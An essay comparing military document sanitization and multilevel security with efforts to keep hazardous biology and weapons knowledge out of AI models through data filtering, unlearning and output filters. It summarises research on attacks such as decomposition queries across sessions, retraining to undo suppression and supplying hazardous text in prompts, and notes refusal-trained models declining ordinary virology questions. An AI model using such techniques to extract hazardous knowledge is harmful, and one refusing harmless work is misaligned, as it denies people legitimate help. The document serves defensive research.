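# Sanitizing and downgrading secrets, and the comparison with filtering hazardous knowledge from AI

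## Why releasing part of a secret is hard, and where AI developers meet the problem

Sanitization means removing the sensitive parts of a document so that the rest can go to people who had no right to see the original. Armies and intelligence agencies do this routinely. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have also tried to build machines that hold data of several secrecy levels and show each reader only what that reader is permitted to see, a goal they call multilevel security. They found exact rules for keeping secrets in but none for deciding when a sanitized document is fit to release, and that decision is still largely made by people.

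AI developers now face a similar decision. A model trained on a large share of the public internet can pick up hazardous knowledge, which would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. Much of the same knowledge is useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. A developer can try to remove the hazardous part from the training text, the finished model or the model's answers, and somebody then has to judge whether enough of it is gone.

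### Levels, clearances and two rules

The United States sorts its official secrets into three levels. Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". People hold clearances at the same three levels, each granted after investigators have checked the person's background and found them trustworthy up to that level. Some subjects also have their own compartment, which requires separate clearance. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) gives the example of a document marked both Secret and Nuclear, which only people with a Secret clearance and clearance for the nuclear compartment can read.

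The scheme worked fairly well with paper, because a document cannot leak through a safe or a pencil unless the person using it cooperates. On a shared computer, a file can leak without the reader's cooperation. Landwehr pointed out that the reader probably did not write the program that displays the file, and whoever did may have built it to keep a copy.

David Bell and Len LaPadula, working at the research organisation MITRE on a project for the US Air Force, developed a mathematical model to deal with this. It treats running programs as subjects and files as objects, and it gives each of them a level. A program's level is the one at which it is currently running, which may be lower than its user's clearance but never higher. The model then permits an access only if it keeps two rules:

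- No reading up: a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*).
- No writing down: *s* may write to *o* only if level(*o*) ≥ level(*s*).

When levels include compartments, one level is "≥" another if its sensitivity is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Two levels can therefore be incomparable, in which case users at each level may not read the other level's files.

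The purpose of the ban on writing down is less obvious than that of the ban on reading up. Suppose a programmer with no clearance writes a handy utility for sorting files and leaves it on the system, and an administrator cleared to Secret runs it. The utility now runs at Secret, so it may read Secret files. If it copies what it reads into an unclassified file, the programmer can open that file later. Nobody has read up at any step, so only the ban on writing down can stop the leak. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* traces the rule to fear of exactly this kind of attack, a fear that had grown after the Pentagon found that its worldwide command system was vulnerable to it.

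The model was also attractive because one could prove things about it. If every permitted operation preserves the two rules, a system that starts in a secure state stays in one.

### The exception that carries the weight

Taken literally, the rules let information move only upward, and most organisations cannot work that way. Anderson describes intelligence analysts who read Top Secret decrypts and write Secret reports for political leaders and officers in the field. These reports must not reveal a source, because an enemy might capture them. American planners draw up troop movements at a high classification level and send them as orders to units at lower levels. Rick Smith writes in Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* that modern forces want information about targets to pass from technical intelligence to mission planners, then to the units that strike and the crews that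 maintain their equipment. Each group tends to work at a lower level than the one before, so the information moves downward, against the rules.

Bell and LaPadula provided for this with the trusted subject, a program or person allowed to write information down to a lower classification level because it can be relied on not to leak. The standard example is a word processor that helps an analyst cut a Top Secret document down to Secret. But a trusted subject is by definition exempt from the rules, so they can't be used to check whether it does its job well. Landwehr noted that sanitization and downgrading "can only be handled using the trusted process concept", and that designers got little guidance from the model on which processes to trust. Under the model, they had to either give up functions they needed or rely heavily on trusted programs.

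A dispute that Anderson recounts shows how much the exception leaves open. The computer scientist John McLean defined a system that keeps both rules but lets any user ask the administrator to lower the level of any file temporarily. Uncleared users can then read everything without anyone breaking a rule. Bell objected that the model did not allow labels to be changed. McLean answered that the model did not state this restriction. The usual remedy is an extra principle, called tranquility, under which labels either never change while the system runs or never change in a way that violates the security policy. This closes McLean's loophole but leaves the important question of when a label *ought* to change to a policy that somebody else has to write.

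### What it takes to clean a document

Landwehr's survey distinguishes two ways to lower a document's classification. Sanitization removes the sensitive parts, after which the rest may deserve a lower level. Downgrading changes only the level, typically because someone has found that it was too high from the start. Landwehr uses "the sanitization problem" for the difficulty of knowing when enough sensitive content has been removed. In 1981, organisations relied on the document's author and a security officer to work this out.

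Officials cannot decide what to release by checking the pieces one at a time. Landwehr gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption reading "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified on its own, but the two together might be Top Secret. This is called the aggregation problem. Obama's order addresses it by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association that meets the standard for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal. In the related inference problem, a reader deduces protected information from information the reader is allowed to see. Computers made both problems worse, since a single database query can combine material that a clerk with a filing cabinet would never have put together.

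Smith considers it very hard to automate access restrictions that keep secrets from flowing to the wrong reader, and "almost impossible" to automate sanitization, for two reasons. First, software hides data from the people who use it. A Microsoft Word file can contain large amounts of text that its owner believes they deleted, and cutting and pasting can carry deleted passages into a new file. Second, telling more sensitive material from less sensitive material takes some intellect, and unmarked text often contains nothing a program could use to tell them apart.

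Hidden data is the easier of Smith's two obstacles to overcome. It is a fault of file formats, and an office can avoid much of it by releasing plain text or a printout. A better format does not remove the second obstacle, the need for judgement. Language models challenge this part of Smith's argument, because a program can now read unmarked text and assess what it is about. AI developers use such programs to filter for hazardous knowledge, so their experience is some evidence on whether the second obstacle remains.

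### How an AI model comes to know things

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, called the training data or corpus, by adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. Information from the text ends up spread across the weights, so nobody can simply look it up and erase it. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, deleting information from a model "is not like deleting data from a database".

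Data filtering works on the corpus, before any of this happens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for keeping weapons-related biology out of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers had another language model extract a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers of the kind they wanted to exclude. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than nine in ten, passed through. The others can go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. For most of the training text, though, they left the classifier out and dropped every document the keywords caught, 8.42 per cent of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting hazardous text in.

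Unlearning changes an existing model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. Bogen and colleagues criticize the term for covering two aims, removal and suppression. Removal, strictly speaking, means training a new model on a corpus without the offending documents. This is data filtering applied after the first model was trained, and it requires another full training run. Most methods presented as unlearning for language models attempt suppression, which takes less computation and makes certain outputs less likely, but does not guarantee that the model will never produce them. An output filter leaves the model unchanged. It checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces the bad ones, and it is often a trained classifier itself.

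### Two places where release happens

As in the security problem, these techniques control the release of information, and they do so at two points. The first is training, when information passes from the raw corpus to the model. The developer holds the full text and decides which documents the model learns from, so the model is in the position of the reader with the lower clearance. The second is use, when information passes from the model to the user. The model is now the source and may hold a great deal that the user should not have, so an output filter or training to refuse limits what gets through. Unlearning comes between the two and tries to remove knowledge that the developer carelessly let into the model during training.

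*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should treat control over a language model's outputs as a security problem and borrow standard tools such as access controls. None of these papers makes the division into two release points, though Bogen and colleagues' distinction between removal and suppression comes closest.

Two recent proposals differ over where developers should control hazardous knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves it in the model. Its method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The company's software can write the marker at the start of the model's turn, but a user's message cannot. The marker is therefore something like a clearance granted for one conversation. The paper concedes that if someone gets round the marker, the knowledge is all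 still there. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) grants that developers really want to control the capability users can reach, and that filtering the corpus is an awkward way to do so when knowledge has both good and bad uses. It recommends filtering anyway, because the safeguards that developers add after training are still too weak.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor inputs and filter outputs. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter or retrain it, and O'Brien and colleagues stress that the developer cannot recall the copies. For an open-weight model, then, the training data is the last place where the developer has full control over what gets out.

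Carefully filtering the training data also doesn't determine what a model will tell a user. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number deleted from the training data, which a model may still produce because it has learned how telephone numbers look. Their remarks on output filters suggest another problem. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps the knowledge even if the model has lost it. Similarly, a trusted subject has to read the Top Secret paragraph in order to withhold it.

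### Owners, labels and harm

The comparison is weak in at least two places. Classified information has an owner and a label. Obama's order allows officials to classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. Each document must carry its classification level, the identity of the official who classified it, the reason for classifying it and instructions for declassification, and must show which portions are classified. Someone sanitizing a document therefore starts with a text that is already marked, though the markings may be wrong.

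Most hazardous knowledge is public and unlabeled, in journals and textbooks. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and much of what worries AI developers starts out as basic science. Developers therefore have to create the labels as well as act on them, as O'Brien and colleagues do with a keyword list and a classifier. It is far from clear which knowledge should be labeled hazardous. Few people would want a model trained without high-school chemistry, but Bogen and colleagues observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from that curriculum.

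The other strain concerns what counts as failure. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defines a compromise as access to information by someone who lacks the clearance or the need to know, whether or not it causes harm. An official weighs the likely damage once, when choosing the classification level, and after that any disclosure to an unauthorized person is a breach. Under Obama's order, information stays classified even after an unauthorized disclosure, so a system that passes on one Secret paragraph has failed even if a newspaper printed the paragraph last week.

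AI companies judge their models by how much an answer adds to what the user could already do. O'Brien and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's warning that a coming model could reach a critical capability level, which they describe as one of "harmful novice uplift", meaning dangerous help to a beginner. They also quote Anthropic, which could not rule out that a model would "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or making weapons of mass destruction. By that standard, a chatbot that repeats a page of a virology textbook may do no harm if the user could have opened the book, but the page might matter a good deal if the user would never have known which book to open.

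This leaves the AI developer more room for error, because a filter can miss many things and still be effective. It also makes success harder to establish. A security officer can compare the outgoing text with a marked original, but the developer must estimate what users could have done without the model, which varies by user.

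## What theory shows about inference and aggregation

To judge how much an answer helps, a developer has to know what the user already knew. Database researchers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to work out which secrets people could deduce from records they were allowed to see. In 1996 the US National Computer Security Center published a survey of their work, the *NCSC Technical Report* by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues. It points out that a secret can leak this way without a break-in, even when the system follows all its rules, because people can deduce it from what the information means.

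### Deducing a secret

The survey sorts inference channels, which are ways to infer high data from low data, by how firmly the low data support the conclusion. The scheme comes from a paper by Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993).

In a deductive channel, a user can prove the secret from low data. Suppose a database reports average salaries but blocks any question about a single person. A user asks for the average in a department of ten and gets 50,000, then asks for the average of everyone there except the head and gets 48,000. The database answers both questions because neither is about a single person. The ten salaries total 500,000 and the nine without the head's total 432,000, so the head must earn 68,000.

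In an abductive channel, the proof needs an extra assumption that the reader might happen to know. Garvey and colleagues imagine a database that keeps names in one unclassified table and salaries in another, and classifies only the table linking them. The designer then adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Anyone who remembers when a colleague joined can now find that colleague's row and read the salary, even though the unclassified tables don't link dates to names.

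A probabilistic channel exists when someone can use lower-classified data to infer a secret with a probability above some acceptable limit. For example, an aircraft's destination may be secret while its range, payload and departure airfield are not. Together, these three facts can rule out most of the places it could be going. The data's owner has to decide how few possible destinations may remain.

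### Collections that are more secret than their parts

Ashby and colleagues also divide the aggregation problem into two kinds that differ greatly in difficulty. One concerns sensitive associations. For example, the names of companies and government agencies are public, but which company works for which agency may be secret. This problem has a good solution. The designer stores the link in a separate table and classifies that table, and the ordinary rules of multilevel security then protect the link.

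The other kind concerns size. The standard example is an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. Researchers had found no general way to enforce such a rule, partly because nobody could say how many entries should make a collection classified. The survey describes an imaginary company where each employee's degree is unclassified, but the full list would reveal which critical technologies the company works on. It suggests several possible thresholds, including ten employees, ten per cent of employees, and all employees with blue eyes. Some army systems used a fixed number. Victoria Ashby found rules under which more than five records were secret and fewer were not, so a user could presumably have assembled a secret collection by requesting a few records at a time.

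The survey cites the computer scientist Catherine Meadows for the view that size-based rules are fundamentally unsound, and adds that the lack of good mechanisms for enforcing them is therefore unsurprising. According to Lunt's summary in Burns, some people who heard Ashby's army example at a 1991 workshop had a similar complaint. They felt that the rules should protect whatever one could infer from the records, rather than the set of records itself. An agency probably cares little about its phone numbers and a good deal about how many people work in each department. Once it specifies that the headcounts are the secret, it has an inference problem, which is hard but at least well defined. The defence of size-based rules is practical. An office that treated every phone number as secret could hardly function, and a crude limit may be better than none.

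### What the reader already knows

To make inference manageable, many researchers assumed that the database contains everything a reader reasons from and everything the reader might conclude. Under this closed-world assumption, a designer can search for chains of reasoning that lead from low data to high data. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer noted, however, that for most interesting systems of inference, a program will find a chain if one exists but may run forever if none does.

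The assumption fails when a reader remembers a colleague's start date. Readers also bring specialist training, common knowledge and common sense, and Sushil Jajodia writes in his paper in Burns that it is "impossible to determine precisely what a user 'knows'". The 1996 survey concludes that the inference problem therefore has no general solution.

The survey includes an argument by Donald Marks that a system can check for inferences that rely on outside reasoning without knowing that reasoning. If a chain of outside reasoning led from a low item to a high one, the two would go together in the records, so if they don't, no such chain exists. The check raises false alarms when items go together by coincidence, and it works only if the protected fact is in the database. An AI developer has no table of all hazardous facts to check against.

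### Trackers and noise

The salary trick has been in the literature since the 1970s. Designers of statistical databases tried to stop it by refusing queries that covered too few people or nearly everyone. They refused the latter because subtracting the result from the total would expose the few people left out. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing such queries almost never works. A tracker is a permitted query that helps a user compute the answer to a forbidden one. The average of the nine salaries, for example, is a tracker for the head of department's salary.

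A more powerful version, the general tracker, works for everyone in the database. Denning and colleagues describe a college with twelve employees, where a query must cover between two and ten people. A user wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The men and Dodd earn $119,000. The women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding these totals counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total payroll of $194,000 from the sum of $209,000 leaves her salary, $15,000. The user can get the payroll by adding the men's total to the women's, and can reuse the split between men and women to find anyone else's pay.

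If *n* is the number of people in the database and *k* is the size of the smallest group it will report on, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people can serve as a general tracker. Almost all databases contain such a group. Raising *k* far enough to rule out general trackers makes the database useless for statistics, and Denning and colleagues found that the records are still not safe.

A database could instead remember what each user has asked. *Inference Control*, another chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, gives two reasons why this usually fails. The computation grows, often exponentially, and the operator can't rule out that users are colluding or that one person has registered twice.

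Statisticians therefore began adding random noise to published figures. If the database in the salary example shifts each average by a random amount of up to 500, the total for ten people may be wrong by up to 5,000 and the total for nine by up to 4,500. The user's estimate of the head's salary may then be off by as much as 9,500, although each published average is accurate to about one per cent.

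Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, turned this idea into a theory of how much noise is enough. It compares two databases that differ in one person's record and requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The values of ε add up over several answers, so an operator can set a total budget and stop answering when the sum reaches it.

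Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but it is not meant to stop people from learning general facts. If a survey finds that heads of department earn 40 per cent more than their staff, people can estimate a particular head's salary even if that head refused to take part. This is acceptable for privacy, because the purpose of statistics is to establish general facts, but it is a problem when the general fact is itself hazardous. If fifty papers describe a way of making a pathogen more infectious, removing the influence of any one of them changes little. The privacy budget carries over to AI more easily than this guarantee does.

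### Harmless answers, harmful whole

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues called for treating control of a model's outputs as a security problem, partly because of aggregation. A complex harmful text consists of parts and a structure that joins them. A harmful program, for instance, may consist of functions that also appear in ordinary software. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, and an output filter that sees one answer at a time can only ensure that each answer is acceptable by itself. Glukhov and colleagues call defending against this "futile" in most cases.

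They also admit that the argument applies only to a user who already has the structure and knows which parts to ask for. In their extreme case, a model allowed to print single letters can in principle spell out any forbidden text, but only for someone who already knows the text and so learns nothing. Separate answers therefore help a great deal if the parts are hard to make and the plan is obvious, but they may help very little if the plan is the hard part, unless the model supplies the plan too, which the authors think possible.

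This resembles the company that secretly works for an agency, where the parts are public but the link between them is sensitive. A database designer can move the link to a separate table, but that isn't possible with a model's weights, and the user may find the link elsewhere.

The paper has two stricter results about filters that judge meaning. One uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, as the paper concedes. The other result assumes that a model will encode its answer in any way the user asks. Any innocent-looking text might then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that sees only the answer has to block everything if it must never miss a harmful text. This result does not apply to filters that also consider the user's request, as the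 paper acknowledges, or to developers who can accept some misses.

An appendix borrows directly from Bell and LaPadula. It gives every user, model, tool and file a level and lets information flow in only one direction. It develops the rules for integrity, to keep untrustworthy text away from trusted tools, and notes that they can be adapted to confidentiality. The rules alone would be too restrictive, so an approved filter may let through information they would otherwise block.

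The paper does not compare this filter to a trusted subject, but it has the same job, and again the rules don't establish whether it does that job well. The paper proposes making the filter simple enough to check by having it choose from templates that people have approved in advance. This improves on a trained classifier, whose mistakes nobody can list. But it also severely limits what the model can do, since the paper notes that fixed templates for both questions and answers turn the model into a large lookup table.

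### Measuring leakage

If some leakage is unavoidable, a developer needs to know how much there is. In 1986, Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure for databases called INFER. It gives the share of a reader's uncertainty about a secret that a piece of lower-classified data removes, from 0 for no help to 1 for complete disclosure. Ashby and colleagues valued it for treating inference as a matter of degree, but repeated two faults that its inventors had found. One can rarely calculate how uncertain the reader still is. The measure also doesn't account for the effort required, so an encrypted message counts as fully disclosed because a reader could in theory try every key.

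Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a similar measure for language models. Take a question whose answer the developer wants to withhold, and let *p* be the probability that the user gives to the correct answer. Then, with natural logarithms,

leakage = *p*(after) × ln [ *p*(after) / *p*(before) ]

A user who faces four options with no idea which is right gives the right one a probability of 0.25. If the model's answers raise this to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. The logarithm is multiplied by the final probability because on its own it would score a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With the multiplication, the small rise scores 0.02 and the large one 1.98.

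The paper replaces the human user with a second language model, whose probabilities can be read directly. This fixes both of INFER's faults, since the second model also draws only the conclusions it can, but it fixes them for just that one reader. In the experiment, small models learned more about hazardous biology and chemistry from a larger, filtered model by asking indirect questions than by trying to trick it past its safeguards, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of four comparisons.

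The authors then ask what it would take to guarantee that leakage stays below a cap. Their mechanism, adapted from a method for protecting people who answer surveys, withholds answers at random. Suppose a single answer can leak at most 1.15 on average, and the developer wants no more than 0.115 per question. The model must then answer one time in ten and return a blank the rest of the time. For a user who asks *k* questions, the paper proves that

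total leakage ≤ *k* × (cap per question) + (dependence between answers)

If the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, the last term is zero. The bound for ten questions is then 10 × 0.115 = 1.15, as much as one unrestricted answer could leak.

The dependence term accounts for aggregation. Suppose a secret digit is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either random digit alone gives no information about the secret, so an answer disclosing just one has zero leakage and would pass under any cap, but two answers that together disclose both digits reveal the secret completely. A developer who measures each answer on its own will miss such a pair, as would an official who classified Landwehr's photograph and caption separately.

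The cap also affects ordinary users, who get only one answer in ten wherever the developer applies random withholding. The paper also proves that any mechanism that meets the cap can be very informative only about matters that the answer to the harmful question does not settle, or by making the attacker more confident of something harmless. A vaccine researcher whose questions overlap with an attacker's may lose a lot of information, but someone studying medieval history loses none.

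The measure counts only belief in the correct harmful answer, so a defender can lower it by deceiving the attacker into believing something harmless. Militaries have deliberately used databases this way. One speaker at the 1991 workshop described an Air Force airlift system that had to hold cover stories, such as a false destination for a mission. A chatbot that gave false biology to users who seemed suspicious would also mislead the students among them.

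### From worst-case bounds to real risk

Actual leakage may be well below the bound of 1.15. Suppose a single fact accounts for the whole 1.15, and a user asks for it ten times. The chance of getting at least one real answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, so the expected leakage is about 0.75. Some statistical databases tie their random choices to the wording of the query, so repeating a query gives the same result. A model that did this would keep expected leakage at 0.115 until the user rephrased the question.

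The guarantee also has to hold for every user in a class that the developer chooses, and how much an answer leaks depends on what the user already knows. An answer leaks 4.05 if it takes a beginner from 0.01 to 0.9, but 0.11 if it takes an expert from 0.8 to 0.9. The developer must therefore say what users might already know. Database researchers avoided this problem by assuming a closed world.

A person can also be confident in the right answer but unable to use it. Garvey and colleagues suggested assigning a score to every step of an inference and every assumption it needs, and treating a secret as reasonably safe when the total is high enough. The 2024 measure doesn't count the work between knowing a fact and doing harm with it, which for weapons may be most of the difficulty.

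Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the budget round and ask how many questions an attacker needs. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities, each answer leaks *I* bits, and the attacker accepts a chance *e* of being wrong, the number of questions is at least

[ (1 − *e*) × log₂ *K* − 1 ] / *I*

With 1,024 possibilities, a 10 per cent chance of error and a tenth of a bit per answer, the formula gives 80 questions. Halving the leakage doubles the number to 160. The paper also states a simpler bound, log(1/*e*)/*I*, for secrets of every kind, but it can't be right for a yes-or-no secret that one answer fully reveals. The formula above treats each answer as an independent clue, so it does not cover cases like the two digits.

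Bounds of this sort suggest limiting how many questions each user may ask. That requires knowing who is asking, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a defender cannot tell from requests alone whose answers someone is pooling. They conclude that an effective defence also needs something such as a reliable way to link accounts to people, a barrier to opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Better models may make defence harder. According to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), if the training text already supports a harmful combination, a model comes closer to supplying it as it gets better at answering permitted questions.

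A limit on the number of questions is open to the same objection as the army's five-record rule, because both go by size, and two well-chosen answers can matter more than two hundred others. The leakage measure is better in this respect, because the developer must name a harmful question and ask how much closer the answers bring someone to solving it. But it works only for questions somebody has thought to write down.

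## What experiments show about filtering and unlearning

Many experiments on hazardous knowledge use the same multiple-choice test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Subject-matter experts wrote it to cover facts that are closely related to dangerous work but not dangerous themselves. One biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy would learn. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The score is a cruder measure than leakage because it is based on which options a model picks, not on how much a user would learn.

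A model can also get many of the biology questions right without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together, and measured which answer it assigned the highest probability.

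### Training on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter by training models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from text filtered with the keyword list, which has 6,178 terms. In one trial on labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the unwanted ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues searched more than 400 million documents, and even with the classifier, the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

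The strictest filter used only the keyword list, even on the specialised text used at the end of training. The score on the 868 questions fell from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent, and the score on the second test fell from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. The authors suspect that models can still answer some multiple-choice questions by rules of thumb. Average performance on four general tests changed little, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. In another version, the classifier kept harmless documents that the keyword list would have removed from the final stage, and the average was 57.9 per cent, higher than the unfiltered model's.

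*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing. Measured the same way, the multiple-choice score in O'Brien's experiment fell by 42 per cent, though the questions and models were different.

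Both experiments started with models that had little relevant knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested a 14-billion-weight model that scored 79 per cent on the biology questions before any treatment. Reducing such a model's score to chance would be a much larger change, and neither experiment shows that filtering could do it.

The Anthropic team's results also bear on judgement, which Smith had named as the obstacle to automatic sanitization. The team compared several classifiers on test documents that a language model had written, and the best was a large model given a written description of harmful content. When the team added this classifier to its filter as a second check on the real corpus, the resulting models did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filtering. The team thinks the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A program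 can now judge unmarked text, but the team found out how well this one judged only by training new models on the filtered corpus.

### Cutting words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a harmful paragraph or remove the harmless pages around it. Keeping the paragraph is a risk because models can learn from short fragments of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. The paper's own filter removes single words and phrases, as an official might black out lines in a file.

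The models in this experiment had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few for any worrying skill in weapons, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss elsewhere. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model.

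Commercial practice is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

### What a filtered model can still use

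A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers their filter was meant to exclude. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. The same would happen if a model found the abstract through a search tool.

According to the paper, a user with such a tool could look up the passage without the model, so the model may add little. The paper also suggests that a company could make use of this weakness by training a model without the hazardous text, keeping that text in a separate database and connecting the database only for trusted users. Multilevel security handles this kind of problem well because it controls who may open which file, though someone would still have to decide which files belong in the database.

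Researchers also tried something like the military's cover stories by training models on false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Removed or only hidden

Bogen and colleagues distinguished removing knowledge from suppressing it, a difference researchers can test by training the model further and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. In O'Brien's experiment, the filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

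A second trial compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble the internal activity that hazardous text triggers. Further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. The text could not have taught the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* similarly found that undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method, took much less retraining than undoing the word-level filter, and that the gap widened in larger models.

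Filtering is not permanent either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone able to retrain a model a little could probably retrain it more. They expect collecting good text to be harder, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. One advantage of circuit breaking is that it stopped models from using hazardous text in the prompt. Models with both protections held up best overall, but none withstood an attack that combined retraining with hazardous text in the prompt.

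Multiple-choice scores can also make suppression look more complete than it is. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, RMU reduced the 14-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions to 22.9 per cent, slightly below guessing. When the model had to write its own answers, the language models acting as judges marked only 8.4 per cent as correct. Yet at least one of three judges found usable procedures, quantities or similar detail in 13.8 per cent of the answers, so some answers marked wrong evidently still contained useful information. On questions whose correct answer contained such detail, the share was 38.7 per cent.

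### Labelling instead of deleting

Token Inoculation, the method from *Mark, Don't Erase*, ties hazardous answers to a marker without trying to remove anything. The researchers put the marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, much as an official marks the classified portions of a document. A program labels each sentence by comparing it with two groups of keywords, one about manipulation and one about clinical work. The researchers then train the model on the same hazardous questions with and without the marker.

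Without the marker, the model's score on the hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below guessing because a refusal counts as wrong. Its average on other tests of biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Training the same model simply to refuse lowered the hazardous score to 1.9 per cent but cut the other average to 47.9, because the model also began refusing harmless questions. When the model wrote its own answers, it still refused 30 per cent of ordinary virology questions after Token Inoculation, compared with 48 per cent after plain refusal training.

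One paper argues that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about what it must refuse. The experiment testing this varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous part of the training from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that knew more hazardous biology after training were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54).

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* seems to contradict this. Its filtered models, which knew almost no medicine, learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did. The paper attributes this to the model only having to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore be able to refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it, but it needs that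 knowledge to distinguish between requests within the subject, as it must if a developer wants it to help vaccine researchers and stop weapon makers.

### Inferring what the filter removed

A filter that looks for documents discussing a hazardous fact may miss others that only imply it. This creates an inference problem in which the model is the reader. Several earlier experiments had trained models on facts stated outright. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can also infer a fact that many training documents only hint at.

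The researchers gave code names to five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo. They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving a relation such as its distance from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. Together the statements determine the city's position, though no single one identifies it. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

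Another task resembles a pure case of the aggregation problem. Each training document reported a single coin flip, and the model had to work out how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether the chance of heads is 70 or 80 per cent. The models were not very accurate, but those trained on the more biased coin consistently gave more weight to the higher figure. The other three tasks were to identify arithmetic functions from their inputs and outputs, to do the same for an unlabelled mixture of two functions, and to deduce hidden values of 0 or 1 from whether their sums were odd or even.

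The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition and did poorly on the mixture. Results varied with the wording of the question. The authors thought models of that time were unlikely to do anything similar with dangerous knowledge, because that would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

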